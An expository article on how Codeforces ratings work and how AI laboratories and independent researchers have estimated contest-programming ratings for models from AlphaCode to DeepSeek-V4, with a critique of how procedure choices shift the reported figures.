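# Codeforces ratings as a measure of AI coding ability

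## How Codeforces ratings and titles work

Codeforces is a website that runs programming contests. Contestants write short programs to solve algorithmic problems within a time limit. The site tests the programs automatically and gives each contestant a numerical rating. The rating system is related to the Elo system used in chess. The gap between two contestants' ratings predicts how often one will finish above the other. Mike Mirzayanov, who created the site, introduced the ratings in 2010.

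AI laboratories began to use the same scale in 2022, when DeepMind estimated a rating of 1238 for AlphaCode, its system for writing contest programs. OpenAI announced a rating of 2727 for its model o3 in December 2024, and a rating of 3455 was reported in February 2026. These ratings are predictions about finishing order among a particular set of people, not test scores, and most of the difficulty in interpreting them comes from that difference.

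### Contests and divisions

Under the default rules that MikeMirzayanov set out, a contest lasts two hours and has five problems, though organisers vary both. All the problems open at once. When a contestant submits a program, the server runs it on a few tests, called pretests, and reports whether it passed. To pass, the program must give the right answer on every test within fixed time and memory limits. A contestant who has solved a problem and given up the right to resubmit it may read rivals' programs for it and propose an input that breaks one, gaining 100 points if the input works and losing 50 if it doesn't. After the contest, the server runs the surviving programs on the main set of tests, which contestants have not seen, and a program that fails any of them earns nothing.

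A problem loses 1/250 of its starting value every minute and another 50 points for each earlier failed attempt, but a correct solution always earns at least 30% of the starting value. The original description of the format on Codeforces gives the example of a 1000-point problem solved after ten minutes, on the third attempt, which earns 1000 − 40 − 100 = 860 points. The easier contests use a simpler rule, which the user djm03178 explains in a guide to scoring. Contestants are ranked by the number of problems they solve, and ties go to whoever has the smaller penalty. The penalty is the sum of the minutes at which each accepted solution was submitted, plus ten for every failed attempt before an accepted solution.

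Codeforces sorts its contests into divisions, from Div. 1 (hardest) to Div. 4 (easiest), and limits entry by rating. Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025) list the limits in *CODEELO*, a benchmark built on the site's contests. Div. 1 takes contestants rated 1900 or more, Div. 2 those up to 2100, Div. 3 those up to 1600 and Div. 4 those up to 1400, while combined Div. 1 + 2 rounds are open to all. Div. 2 contests are by far the most common. Not counting combined rounds, they found 33 Div. 2 contests and three Div. 1 contests held between May and November 2024.

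### The titles

Each rating band has a title. The list below follows the *Rank* documentation for cforces, a Python library for Codeforces data, as of June 2026.

| Rating | Title |
|---|---|
| 0–1199 | Newbie |
| 1200–1399 | Pupil |
| 1400–1599 | Specialist |
| 1600–1899 | Expert |
| 1900–2099 | Candidate Master |
| 2100–2299 | Master |
| 2300–2399 | International Master |
| 2400–2599 | Grandmaster |
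| 2600–2999 | International Grandmaster |
| 3000–3999 | Legendary Grandmaster |
| 4000 and above | "tourist" |

AlphaCode's rating of 1238 makes it a Pupil, the second-lowest title. With a rating of 2727, o3 falls in the International Grandmaster band, and a rating of 3455 would fall in the Legendary Grandmaster band.

In August 2024 Gennady Korotkevich, whose handle is tourist, became the first person to reach a rating of 4000. In *Congratulations*, MikeMirzayanov (2024) named a new top rank after him and asked users for something "a bit more neutral". A few months later, in *So how are the titles after 4000 evaluated?*, Amao_Fox (2025) noticed that the contestant jiangly had the title "Jiangly", which suggests that anyone above 4000 gets their own handle as a title. Nobody held the rank in April 2026, when the highest rating on Codeforces was 3792.

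### From ratings to probabilities

If contestant A has rating rA and contestant B has rating rB, the chance that A finishes above B is

P(A above B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rB − rA)/400))

Two contestants with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of finishing ahead of the other. A 200-point lead raises the higher-rated contestant's chance to about 75%, and a 400-point lead raises it to about 90%. o3's rating of 2727 is in the lower part of the International Grandmaster band, and Legendary Grandmaster starts at 3000. A contestant rated 2727 would have a chance of 1/(1 + 10^(273/400)), or about 17%, of beating one rated 3000.

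The formula is an assumption about how contests turn out, and some evidence supports it. The user WasylF compared it with the results of Codeforces rounds 200 to 350, separately for two divisions, and thought the fit looked good. However, *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021) points out that nobody has published the Codeforces system in the scholarly literature and that it lacks the Bayesian justification some rival systems have.

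MikeMirzayanov (2015), in *Open Codeforces Rating System [updated on October 2015]*, describes how the site uses the formula after a contest. For each contestant, the site adds up the chances that each other contestant will finish higher, then adds one to get the expected place. Before one Div. 1 round in 2015, tourist, rated 3503, had an expected place of about 1.7, and Petr, rated 3029, about 10.7. The site then takes the geometric mean of the expected and actual places, finds the rating that would have made that mean the expected place, and moves the contestant's rating halfway toward it. A small final correction keeps ratings from inflating.

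Someone rated 2400 who competes against 1,000 people rated 2000 would expect to place about 92nd. If they come tenth, the geometric mean of their expected and actual places is about 30. Someone rated 2608 would expect to finish 30th, so the 2400 rating rises by half the difference, 104 points, to 2504. One excellent result therefore moves a rating only part of the way toward the level it suggests, which is reasonable for people who compete every few weeks but inconvenient for a laboratory that wants to rate a new model.

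### Performance ratings, and the trouble with first place

The usual shortcut is to ask what rating would have made the observed result the expected one. This is the performance rating. Quan and colleagues compute it by inserting the model into the final standings of a past contest at rank m and solving

m = sum over the human contestants of 1 / (1 + 10^((r − ri)/400))

for r, where ri is the rating of human number i. Each term is the chance that this human finishes above a model rated r. The sum falls steadily as r rises, so at most one value of r fits, and repeated halving of the search interval finds it. They then average the results over many contests.

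With a uniform field the equation can be solved by hand. Let there be 1,000 human contestants, all rated 2000. Then m = 1000 / (1 + 10^((r − 2000)/400)), which rearranges to

r = 2000 + 400 × log10(1000/m − 1)

Rank 20 gives a rating of 2000 + 400 × log10(49), or about 2676. Rank 10 gives about 2798, and first place about 3200. Near the top of the standings, halving the rank adds about 120 rating points, regardless of the gap in contest scores.

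The 3200 deserves suspicion because the calculation ignores how easily the winner won. A model gets 3200 whether it beats the runner-up by a single point or solves every problem in ten minutes. The result depends instead on how many other contestants there are and how highly they are rated. First place against 1,000 people rated 1500 gives a rating of 2700. Against people rated 2000, it gives about 2798 if there are only 100 of them and about 3600 if there are 10,000. The field therefore limits the rating a model can get by winning a Div. 2 contest, where no rated contestant is above 2100.

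That ceiling depends on how expected place is defined. MikeMirzayanov's definition adds 1 to the sum, but the equation of Quan and colleagues does not. Including the 1 barely changes the ratings for ranks 10 and 20 (to 2817 and 2685). Second place then corresponds to a rating of 3200, and first place has no solution, because the sum would have to be zero and it only approaches zero as r grows without limit.

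OpenAI uses a different method, which has the same difficulty at the extreme. According to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the company looks for the rating that makes the model's observed ranks most probable given the humans' ratings, a maximum-likelihood estimate. (The probability formula printed there lacks the "1 +" in the denominator. This must be a slip, since a favourite's chance of winning would otherwise exceed 1.) OpenAI checked that the method recovers the known ratings of human contestants, but it gives no finite rating for a system that always wins. Treating each pairing separately, the probability of such a record is a product of terms 1 / (1 + 10^((ri − r)/400)), one for each human beaten. Every term gets closer to 1 as the system's rating r increases, so a higher rating always fits better. A single defeat makes the estimate finite, so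 the rating of a nearly unbeatable system depends on a handful of losses.

### Problem ratings

Problems also have ratings, which are on the same scale as contestants' ratings and easy to confuse with them. When Codeforces introduced problem ratings, its founder said that in a typical round, a contestant would have a 0.5 probability of solving a problem with the same rating as their own. The probability is 0.75 for a problem rated 200 points below the contestant and 0.9 for one rated 400 points below. In the contests that Quan and colleagues collected, the average problem rating ranged from 1276 in Div. 4 to 2533 in Div. 1.

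By the same formula, a contestant rated 2400 has about a 3% chance of solving a problem rated 3000, and will solve a few over enough contests. Solving one therefore does not make someone a 3000-rated contestant.

The site calculates problem ratings from contestants' results, so they are least reliable when few contestants of a suitable level took part. In *Setting problem difficulties*, tem_shett (2020) complained about Div. 3 in particular, citing a final problem rated 2600. The contestants were rated up to 1600, so that figure has to be an extrapolation of 1,000 points.

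Problem ratings reflect what people find hard, which is a further reason for caution with AI. OpenAI's paper, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, gives o3 a rating of 2724, slightly below the announced 2727. A contestant with that rating should solve a problem rated 2000 about 98% of the time and one rated 2900 about 27% of the time. But only one of o3's 1,162 attempts at one 2000-rated problem was correct, and the problem was counted as unsolved. On a 2900-rated problem, 690 of 1,162 attempts were correct. These two results come from opposite ends of a long table and don't refute the rating, but they show how a model can get the same rating as a person by solving quite different problems.

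### Percentiles

AI labs often convert a rating into a percentile, the share of users rated below it. Percentiles are less stable than ratings because they depend on which users are counted. DeepMind placed AlphaCode, rated 1238, in the top 28% of recently active users, or about the 72nd percentile. OpenAI placed its early reasoning model o1-preview, rated 1258, at the 62nd percentile. AlphaCode's percentile is ten points higher, although its rating is 20 points lower.

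Quan and colleagues published a table of percentiles for all human participants in November 2024, which allows comparison within a single population. GPT-4o, in the first row, is an OpenAI model without the reasoning training of the o1 series.

| Model and rating | Percentile given by its laboratory | Percentile in the table of Quan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 808 | 11th | 31st |
| AlphaCode, 1238 | 72nd (top 28%) | 61st |
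| o1-preview, 1258 | 62nd | 63rd |
| o1, 1673 | 89th | 92nd |

In the table's first row, a rating of 806 is at the 31st percentile, yet OpenAI placed 808 at the 11th. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* refers to the site's leaderboard of active participants, whereas Quan and colleagues used the public ratings of all participants. This difference probably matters a great deal at the low end because of how the site treats newcomers.

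Since 2020, a new account has displayed a rating of 0 while the system internally treats it as 1400, as MikeMirzayanov explained when announcing the change. Over the first six contests, the displayed rating rises to match the internal one through bonuses of 500, 350, 250, 150, 100 and 50 points, which are added to the contestant's actual gains or losses. For example, one account displayed 364 after its first contest in September 2025. Without the 500-point bonus, the change was a loss of 136, so the account's internal rating was 1264. After six contests, both ratings were 1043.

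People who try one contest and never return stay near the bottom of the ratings. In Quan and colleagues' table, the lowest 14% of participants have ratings between about 350 and 440, roughly where a single mediocre contest leaves a new account. Including these people raises the percentile of everyone rated above them, and a count of active contestants would leave many of them out. They can't explain the discrepancy in AlphaCode's percentile, which is off in the other direction and is based on the site's population more than two years earlier.

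## The ratings laboratories reported from simulated contests

The laboratories got these ratings by running a model on a past contest and working out where it would have placed among the people who took part. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, accepted that a live contest gives an unbiased test, but thought it too complex to run and too unstable to serve as a benchmark. To simulate a contest, a laboratory has to decide which past contests to use, how many programs the model may submit, whose tests to judge them with and how quickly to assume the model worked, and each decision can change the rating.

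### AlphaCode

DeepMind tested AlphaCode on all ten Codeforces contests held between 1 and 28 December 2021 that had more than 5,000 participants. For each problem, AlphaCode generated up to a million programs, according to OpenAI's later account. It ran them on the example tests in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99%. A second model then wrote extra inputs, and AlphaCode grouped the surviving programs that gave the same outputs. It chose one program from each group, starting with the largest, because correct programs tend to agree while wrong ones fail in different ways. The researchers submitted up to ten of these programs per problem to Codeforces, which judged them with its own tests.

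DeepMind chose to limit AlphaCode to ten submissions per problem, which Codeforces does not require. With the limit, AlphaCode finished on average in the top 54.3% and used 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved. In two further runs without the limit, it reached the top 48.8% but used 28.8 submissions per solved problem. Li and colleagues concede that people don't compete by submitting so many times, though the rules allow it.

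Speed made a larger difference. Solutions earn fewer points the later they are submitted, and AlphaCode's speed depends on how many chips generate its programs. The average ranking of 54.3% assumes simulated submission times. It would have been 48.4% with no time penalty and 77.2% with the maximum penalty. In one contest, the ranking ranged from 43.6% with no penalty to 95.7%, nearly last place, with the maximum.

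Li and colleagues estimated a rating of 1238 for AlphaCode from the simulated placings. That rating was higher than those of 72% of recently active users, although AlphaCode finished just below the middle of its contests on average. They attribute the difference to stronger contestants entering more often, which makes the field in any one contest better than the population of users. AlphaCode's placings ranged from the top 20.9% in its best contest to the top 73.9% in its worst.

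DeepMind's next version, AlphaCode 2, solved nearly twice as many problems as the original and reached the 85th percentile, according to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. It kept the basic approach of generating up to a million programs and submitting ten.

### OpenAI's models before o3

General-purpose language models started much lower. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a rating of 392. Wizwand's leaderboard *Competitive Programming on Codeforces Rating* lists that figure under the same month but doesn't specify the contests or submission limit.

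OpenAI disclosed more about the models that followed. It tested GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1 on Div. 1 contests from December 2023 and 2024, after the models' training data ended, and also searched the training data for the test problems. GPT-4o got a rating of 808, o1-preview 1258 and o1 1673. All three seem to have been limited to ten submissions per problem, although the appendix of *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes this limit mainly in connection with o3.

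Div. 1 contests measure weak models poorly. Someone rated 1258 has only about a 2% chance of finishing above someone rated 1900, the minimum for entering Div. 1, so a rating near the bottom of such a field depends on very few wins. The gap between AlphaCode's 1238 and o1-preview's 1258 therefore means little, especially since DeepMind used contests with a different mix of contestants.

The clearest evidence of how much the procedure matters comes from o1-ioi. OpenAI made this system by training o1 further on programming problems, in preparation for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. It had three ratings:

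| Method of choosing submissions | o1-ioi's rating |
|---|---|
| Further training only | 1807 |
| Also reject programs that fail the public example tests | 2092 |
| Full selection method | 2214 |

The full method resembles AlphaCode's. The model writes random test inputs, and the system groups programs by their outputs on those inputs. It then scores the programs using a learned scoring function, their errors on the generated tests and their failures on the public tests.

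OpenAI didn't retrain the model between the first row and the last. The rating rose 407 points, from Expert to Master, because the selection method chose better among programs the model could already write. By the rating formula, o1-ioi with the selection method would finish above o1-ioi without it about 91% of the time. Most of the gain, 285 points, came from the simple filter, which any human contestant would apply automatically.

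A looser submission limit can have an even larger effect. At the IOI, o1-ioi scored 213 points with the official limit of 50 submissions per problem. With a limit of 10,000 and no selection method, it scored 362, just above the gold medal threshold.

### o3

OpenAI announced a rating of 2727 for o3 in December 2024, then reported 2724 in its February 2025 paper for an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, which is too small to matter because a three-point lead raises an even chance of winning to only 50.4%. The paper is the more useful source because it describes the method and includes results for each problem.

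The test set consisted of 12 contests held between 23 December 2023 and 30 August 2024, all after o3's training data ends. OpenAI calls them Division 1 contests, but only four were restricted to Div. 1. The other eight were open to everyone and began with problems rated 800 or 900. OpenAI left out one contest because it contained an interactive problem, which requires the program to exchange messages with the judge and was inconvenient to grade.

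For each of the 102 problems, o3 produced 1,162 programs, or roughly 118,500 in total. A learned scoring function ranked them, and OpenAI had the ten highest-ranked programs for each problem judged. If any passed, the problem counted as solved. Unlike o1-ioi, o3 did not need a human-designed procedure for testing its programs. While reasoning, it often wrote a simple but slow solution and used it to check the outputs of its faster program.

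OpenAI's rules were more generous than the site's in one respect. Human contestants see only the pretest results during a contest, so they can stop working on a wrong program because they believe it works. o3's programs went directly to the full tests, and if one failed, the next program in the ranking was tested. OpenAI argues that pretests in Div. 1 are usually strong and that o3 rarely needed many attempts. The per-problem table supports the second point, as o3 solved 62 of its 73 problems with the first submission.

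A model can work on every problem at once, which no person can do, so for each problem o3 solved, OpenAI gave it the median score of the people who had solved that problem after the same number of failed attempts. This was stricter than necessary, because using o3's real thinking time would have produced a higher rating, provided there was enough hardware to generate all the programs in parallel. The method avoids the wide uncertainty about speed in AlphaCode's results, but it means that 2724 is the rating of a hypothetical contestant who solves what o3 solves at a typical human pace.

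Readers can also use the table to work out what the ranking contributed. It lists each problem's pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten randomly chosen programs is correct. These chances add up to an expected total of about 62 solved problems, compared with the 73 that o3 solved with ranking.

The extra 11 or so came largely from problems on which o3 was nearly always wrong. On problem 1916E, rated 2300, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct. Ten random choices would have included one of them about 5% of the time, but the scoring function ranked a correct program first. On six of the problems that o3 failed, it had written at least one correct program, but the scoring function ranked none in the top ten. One was 1943B, the 2000-rated problem with a single correct program. Ranking was unnecessary on 1965D, rated 2900, because more than half of the programs were correct.

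o3 produced no correct program for the remaining 23 problems, including all ten rated 3500. Two of the 23 are rated only 1900 and 2000, but each is the last problem of its contest and comes directly after one rated 3500, so I suspect their ratings are too low.

OpenAI estimated that o3 would rank among the top 200 active participants worldwide. The paper's appendix states that the "very best human competitors remain much stronger than o3", with solve rates above 85%. OpenAI's data support this, since o3's average solve rate over the 12 contests, calculated from the table, is about 71%. The paper's conclusion is less careful and describes performance that has come to "nearly match the best humans in the world".

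### Gemini 3 Deep Think

In February 2026 Google released an upgraded version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, the Gemini 3 mode for difficult reasoning problems. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, reports "a staggering Elo of 3455 on Codeforces". dhuamanilu (2026), a Codeforces user, noted that Google had obtained the result with "No tools", so the model, unlike o3, couldn't run its programs before submitting them.

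*Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's test in two sentences. Google DeepMind ran the test itself, using 222 problems from contests held between April and October 2025. All were rated above 1500 by clist.by, an independent website that tracks programming contests. The model had one attempt at each problem, while OpenAI allowed ten submissions.

The document does not explain how Google DeepMind converted the results into a rating. This is a serious omission, because the obvious method, placing the model in each contest's standings, requires its score on every problem, and Google DeepMind removed the easy ones. It may have assumed that the model would solve those. Or it may have skipped the standings and looked for the rating at which a contestant would be expected to solve as many of the 222 problems as the model did. These methods could give different ratings,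 and the document does not give the number of problems solved or describe any treatment of time penalties.

Even so, a rating anywhere near 3455 would be a large improvement over o3. A contestant rated 3455 has about a 44% chance of solving a problem rated 3500, according to the formula for problem ratings. All 1,162 of o3's programs failed on each of ten such problems.

### DeepSeek-V4

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek has been much more open about its method. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its V4 models, it collected 114 problems from 14 Div. 1 contests held from May to November 2025. The model wrote 32 programs for each problem, and DeepSeek drew ten at random and had them judged one after another in random order. It used OpenAI's rule for speed, converted the total score into a place in the contest and the place into a rating, and averaged over all possible draws. The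 overall rating is the mean for the 14 contests.

The model card on Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* page lists a rating of 3206 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the V4 models, at its maximum reasoning effort and 2919 at the next setting down. The 287-point difference is about 72% of the width of the International Grandmaster band.

DeepSeek picked V4-Pro's ten programs at random, without the kind of scoring function that helped o3 solve about 11 extra problems, so 3206 is the more conservative figure in that respect. The tests are a weaker point because DeepSeek's own experts constructed the suite, whereas DeepMind submitted AlphaCode's programs to Codeforces and OpenAI checked its grading against the site's. Incomplete tests let wrong programs pass. Li and colleagues found that 30% to 60% of the programs that passed in older collections of contest problems were wrong, and that additional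 tests cut this to 4%. DeepSeek's description of its benchmark includes no comparable figure.

The four best-documented procedures differ on almost every point:

| System | Programs per problem | Submission limit | Choice of submissions | Tests | Treatment of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | Up to a million | 10 | Filtering and grouping | Codeforces | Simulated times |
| o3 | 1,162 | 10 | Learned score | Full tests, checked against Codeforces | Human median |
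| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 1 | 1 | None | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32 | 10 | Random | DeepSeek's own | Human median |

Ratings are safer to compare within one laboratory's table than across laboratories. DeepSeek's model card lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 3168 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 3052. V4-Pro's 38-point lead over GPT-5.4 corresponds to a 55% chance of finishing ahead, and 14 contests are too few to reliably distinguish that from an even chance.

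The rating reported under one model name can also change. In September 2026 DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash with a rating of 3471. The table that the hosting company DeepInfra reproduces lists V4-Pro at 3348, 142 points above its earlier rating. V4-Pro's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, also rose from 90.1% to 92.4%, so DeepSeek had probably updated the model or its settings, though it may have changed the contests as well. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) identifies the test behind these ratings only as an internal benchmark.

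### Ranks, titles and missing ratings

As the ratings rose, the laboratories changed how they presented them. DeepMind and OpenAI began with percentiles, but o3's 99.8th percentile left little room to show further improvement, and OpenAI added the claim about the top 200. *DeepSeek-V4* gave an exact rank, placing V4-Pro 23rd among human contestants. These world ranks come from comparing a model's estimated rating with the site's leaderboard, not from contest results. V4-Pro's rank would change if a few strong contestants stopped competing.

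Some laboratories seem to have stopped publishing Codeforces ratings. When Google DeepMind compared Deep Think with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in February 2026, it found no official or self-reported Codeforces figures for either rival, so it ran the tests itself. It left out GPT-5.2 because the connection to OpenAI's service kept timing out. DeepSeek still reports its rating, but the Codeforces row in its September 2026 table is blank for all four rival models: Claude Opus 5.0, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

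None of these documents explains why the figures are missing. It may be partly because a model that rarely loses is hard to rate, but the highest-rated person had a rating of 3792 in April 2026, so the scale had not reached its limit.

Google gave no title or rank with Deep Think's 3455 rating. dhuamanilu placed the model in "Legendary Grandmaster territory", then asked whether anyone with early access had tried it on recent Div. 1 rounds.

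## Independent tests of the reported ratings

Several groups have rated models themselves and described their procedures in enough detail to show where the rating points come from. Some of these groups have a stake in the results. Alibaba's Qwen team, which makes its own models, built one of the main benchmarks, and NVIDIA tested two of its own models.

### Judging programs on Codeforces

For the CodeElo benchmark, Quan and colleagues used a bot to submit each model's programs to Codeforces, which ran them on its own machines against its hidden tests. The site also supplied the special checking programs needed for the about 30% of problems that have more than one right answer.

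Quan and colleagues tested 33 models on 387 problems from 54 contests held between May and November 2024. Each model had eight attempts per problem and lost points for failed attempts. They did not deduct points for time because they assumed that a model would submit within the first minute. They left out Div. 1 contests because most of the models struggled with even the easiest problems there.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, had the highest rating, 1578. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview followed at 1261, and no other model got above 710.

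A typical model's rating varied between contests with a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points. Averaging over 54 contests divides that by about 7.3, leaving an uncertainty of roughly 50 points. This accounts for chance in which contests were included, but not for the researchers' own choices, such as the programming language. They asked models to use C++. When left to choose, models used Python over 95% of the time, and every model they compared had a lower rating in Python than in C++.

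Other researchers have adopted the CodeElo calculation. *Solvita* (2026), which presents a system for improving models' contest programming, uses it but states that it does not claim an official Codeforces rating.

### Fitting a rating to the problems solved

Results in a simulated contest reflect problem-solving, but they also depend on speed and on who else took part. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) removed both of these influences in *LiveCodeBench Pro*. They collected 584 problems from Codeforces and from university and olympiad contests as the contests took place, before solutions appeared online.

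For the Codeforces problems, the researchers recorded whether each model's program passed and calculated the rating that best explained the results. They used the usual formula for problem ratings and a prior, an initial assumption that ratings follow a bell curve, which keeps the estimate finite even for a model that solves every problem.

The models had one attempt per problem and no tools. Problems rated up to 2000 count as easy, those above 2000 and up to 3000 as medium, and those above 3000 as hard.

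| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1992 |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1777 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1442 |

All the easy and medium percentages are multiples of 1/71, so the table probably uses 71 problems in each of those tiers, far fewer than the full 584.

The zero scores on problems rated above 3000 add little information beyond the ratings, although they attracted attention. At o4-mini-high's rating of 2116, a contestant has less than a 1% chance of solving any such problem, so the rating formula predicts a score close to zero. The model's failure on 17% of the easy tier is more surprising, because that tier includes problems rated well below 1400, and a contestant rated 2116 should solve a 1400-rated problem about 98% of the time.

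These scores date from spring 2025. In late May 2026, Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* page, which collects published results, ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first at 2887, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 2439 and GPT-5 at 2176. A contestant rated 2887 has about a 34% chance of solving a problem rated 3000, so the zeros no longer describe the best models. DeepSeek's table lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 3052 in simulated contests, 165 points above its rating on the Codesota page.

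### Uneven skills

Olympiad medalists labelled the problems by the kind of thinking they require, and Zheng, Cheng and colleagues used the labels to calculate a separate rating for each type. The models did best on problems that can be solved with a known technique or a careful derivation, and worst on those whose solution depends on noticing something particular about the problem.

o4-mini-high was above Grandmaster level in only three categories: combinatorics, dynamic programming (building a solution from the answers to smaller cases) and segment trees, a standard data structure. In game theory and several other categories that depend on an unexpected observation, most models fell below 1500. o4-mini-high also dropped to about 1500 on interactive problems, the type that led OpenAI to leave a contest out of o3's test.

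Raw success rates would not have shown some of this. o4-mini-high solved 75% of the problems about two pointers, a simple scanning technique, but only 37% of those about segment trees. The segment-tree problems were much harder, with an average difficulty rating of 2629 against 1777, so the model's own rating was higher on them, at 2495 against 1923.

The researchers also compared 125 failed submissions from o3-mini with 125 from people of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors in the logic of its algorithms than the people did, and 25 fewer in turning a sound algorithm into code. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in NVIDIA's models, which handled standard techniques well but often failed on problems that required experimenting with small cases.

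The models' ratings varied more between problem categories than people's did. A single rating averages over these differences, so it depends on which types of problem a contest contains.

### Tools, repeated attempts and speed

OpenAI reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini, about 600 points above the 2116 that Zheng, Cheng and colleagues measured for o4-mini-high. OpenAI's model could run programs in a terminal and had several attempts per problem.

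To separate the effect of extra attempts from that of tools, the researchers gave o4-mini more attempts without tools. At its medium reasoning setting, its rating rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten. This was still almost 400 points below the rating OpenAI reported, and the researchers conjecture that tools account for most of the gap.

That probably overstates the effect of tools, because OpenAI tested o4-mini at high reasoning effort, so the two results also differ in reasoning setting. With a single attempt, the high setting scored 323 points above the medium one. The researchers gave o4-mini-high at most three attempts because each pass over the problems cost about $200. If ten attempts had helped it as much as they helped the medium setting, it would have reached about 2657, 62 points short of 2719, though a stronger model might gain less from extra attempts. Nobody has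 published a test of the same model at the same setting on the same problems with and without a terminal.

There are still good reasons to think that tools help. A model with a terminal can fix programs that don't compile, run the examples in the problem statement and compare a fast solution with a slow, reliable one. Without a terminal, o4-mini-high produced an unusual number of programs that failed to compile. OpenAI also reported that rejecting programs that failed the public examples raised o1-ioi's rating by 285 points.

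Speed is a separate advantage. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues estimate that assuming infinite typing speed adds 200 to 300 points, though they give no calculation. The criticism applies to CodeElo, which assumed submission in the first minute, but not to o3's 2724 rating, which assumes a typical human pace.

### Choice of contests

The same model can get very different ratings in different contest divisions. In CodeElo, o1-mini was rated 1906 in Div. 3 and 1197 in combined Div. 1 + 2 rounds. Its overall rating of 1578 comes from a mix of contests, mostly Div. 2.

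Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) report a larger gap in *When Elo Lies*. They tested five models on their benchmark of 37 contests from February to September 2025: DeepSeek v3.1, Qwen3 235b, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and o4-mini. DeepSeek v3.1 had a rating of 2070 in Div. 2 and 948 in Div. 4, a difference of 1,122 points.

This is the largest difference they found, but it compares averages of only two contests each. The difference is also odd, because Div. 4 is the easiest division and a model that performs at 2070 should come close to winning there. The tests may be partly responsible. Language models wrote most of the 13,691 test inputs, and another model wrote the checkers for problems with several right answers. The researchers acknowledge that gaps in the tests could let wrong programs pass and inflate ratings. A faulty checker could also reject correct programs.

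Another cause is the rating calculation, which is unreliable at both ends of the standings. This is clearest in NVIDIA's results, because Wang and colleagues list the rank and rating of an 8-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter model in each of 51 contests. Both models had eight attempts per problem and no time penalty.

In Round 1009, a Div. 3 contest with 23,635 people, the smaller model came 178th and the larger one 15th, but both got a rating of 1708. In another Div. 3 contest, the larger model came first among about 24,000 people and got 1699. The formula alone would give a rating of about 2750 for first place against 24,000 people rated 1000, so the calculation seems to have a cap, roughly 100 points above the highest rating allowed in the division. In all 11 of the Div. 3 and Div. 4 contests, the larger model's rating was between 1503 and 1733, however well it did.

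A cap probably also affected the Div. 4 ratings in *When Elo Lies*. Kimi K2 and MiniMax-M2 both averaged exactly 1500.5 there, which would be an unlikely coincidence without a cap. If so, Kimi K2's drop from 2388.5 in Div. 1 to 1500.5 in Div. 4 would be weak evidence of the model's ability.

A model that solves nothing finishes last, and its rating depends on the size and strength of the field. NVIDIA's larger model solved no problems in the Div. 1 contest of Round 1024, came 857th out of 857 and received a rating of 938. Against 857 people rated 2100, someone rated about 930 would expect to beat only one.

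Solving a single problem can raise a model's rating far above this floor. In the Div. 1 contest of Round 1021, the smaller model solved nothing and got 982, while the larger one solved one problem and got 1568, though it placed only 625th out of 651. Four rounds after it got 938, the larger model solved two of seven Div. 1 problems and got 2673. In Round 1015, a combined round, it solved five problems to get 2631, the example that Wang and colleagues highlight.

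### DeepSeek-R1's two ratings

Zheng, Dong and colleagues open with an example that seems to show that the ratings are unreliable. DeepSeek first gave its reasoning model R1 a rating of 2029, then listed the same version at 1530 a few months later. Zheng and colleagues treat the second figure as a revision of the first.

The two figures come from different divisions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used ten Div. 2 contests. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-R1-0528* (2025) page reproduces the later results, which list the original R1 at 1530 and the updated R1-0528 at 1930 in a row labelled "Codeforces-Div1".

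DeepSeek had moved to a harder test, the Div. 1 test, without withdrawing the original R1's rating of 2029. Comparing that rating with the update's 1930 would suggest that R1 had got worse, but its rating on the Div. 1 test had risen by 400 points.

The change of division may not explain the whole 499-point difference. When Zheng, Cheng and colleagues fitted ratings to individual problems, R1 did slightly better in Div. 1 (1319) than in Div. 2 (1191). Their method does not use rank, so it avoids the sharp loss of rating that comes from falling to last place in a simulated Div. 1 contest. DeepSeek may also have changed the number of attempts or the tests.

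### Submission order and repeated runs

A failed attempt loses points only if it comes before a correct one, so when a model writes several programs in advance, the order of submission can affect its result. Zheng, Dong and colleagues compared the best order, which puts a correct program first, with the worst, which puts every failed program first. The largest difference was 394 points, for Qwen3 235b in one Div. 2 contest.

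The average was much smaller. For DeepSeek v3.1, it was 17.4 points with three programs per problem and 70.4 with nine, the most tested. A typical random order would fall between the two extremes, so the likely error is smaller than even these averages.

Averaging over all orders removes the ambiguity. If k of N programs are correct, the expected number of failures before the first success is (N − k)/(k + 1), the formula that Wang and colleagues use. With two correct programs out of eight, the average is two failures, compared with none in the best order and six in the worst. At 50 points per failure, the model loses an average of 100 points from its contest score, rather than 0 or 300. DeepSeek also averages over random orders in *DeepSeek-V4*, so the 394-point effect is not a reason to doubt its ratings.

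Variation between runs is harder to remove. Zheng, Dong and colleagues ran each model three times on the same eight contests. MiniMax-M2's average rating was 1832 in the first run, 1503 in the second and 1483 in the third, a range of 349 points. Kimi K2's averages differed by at most 29 points.

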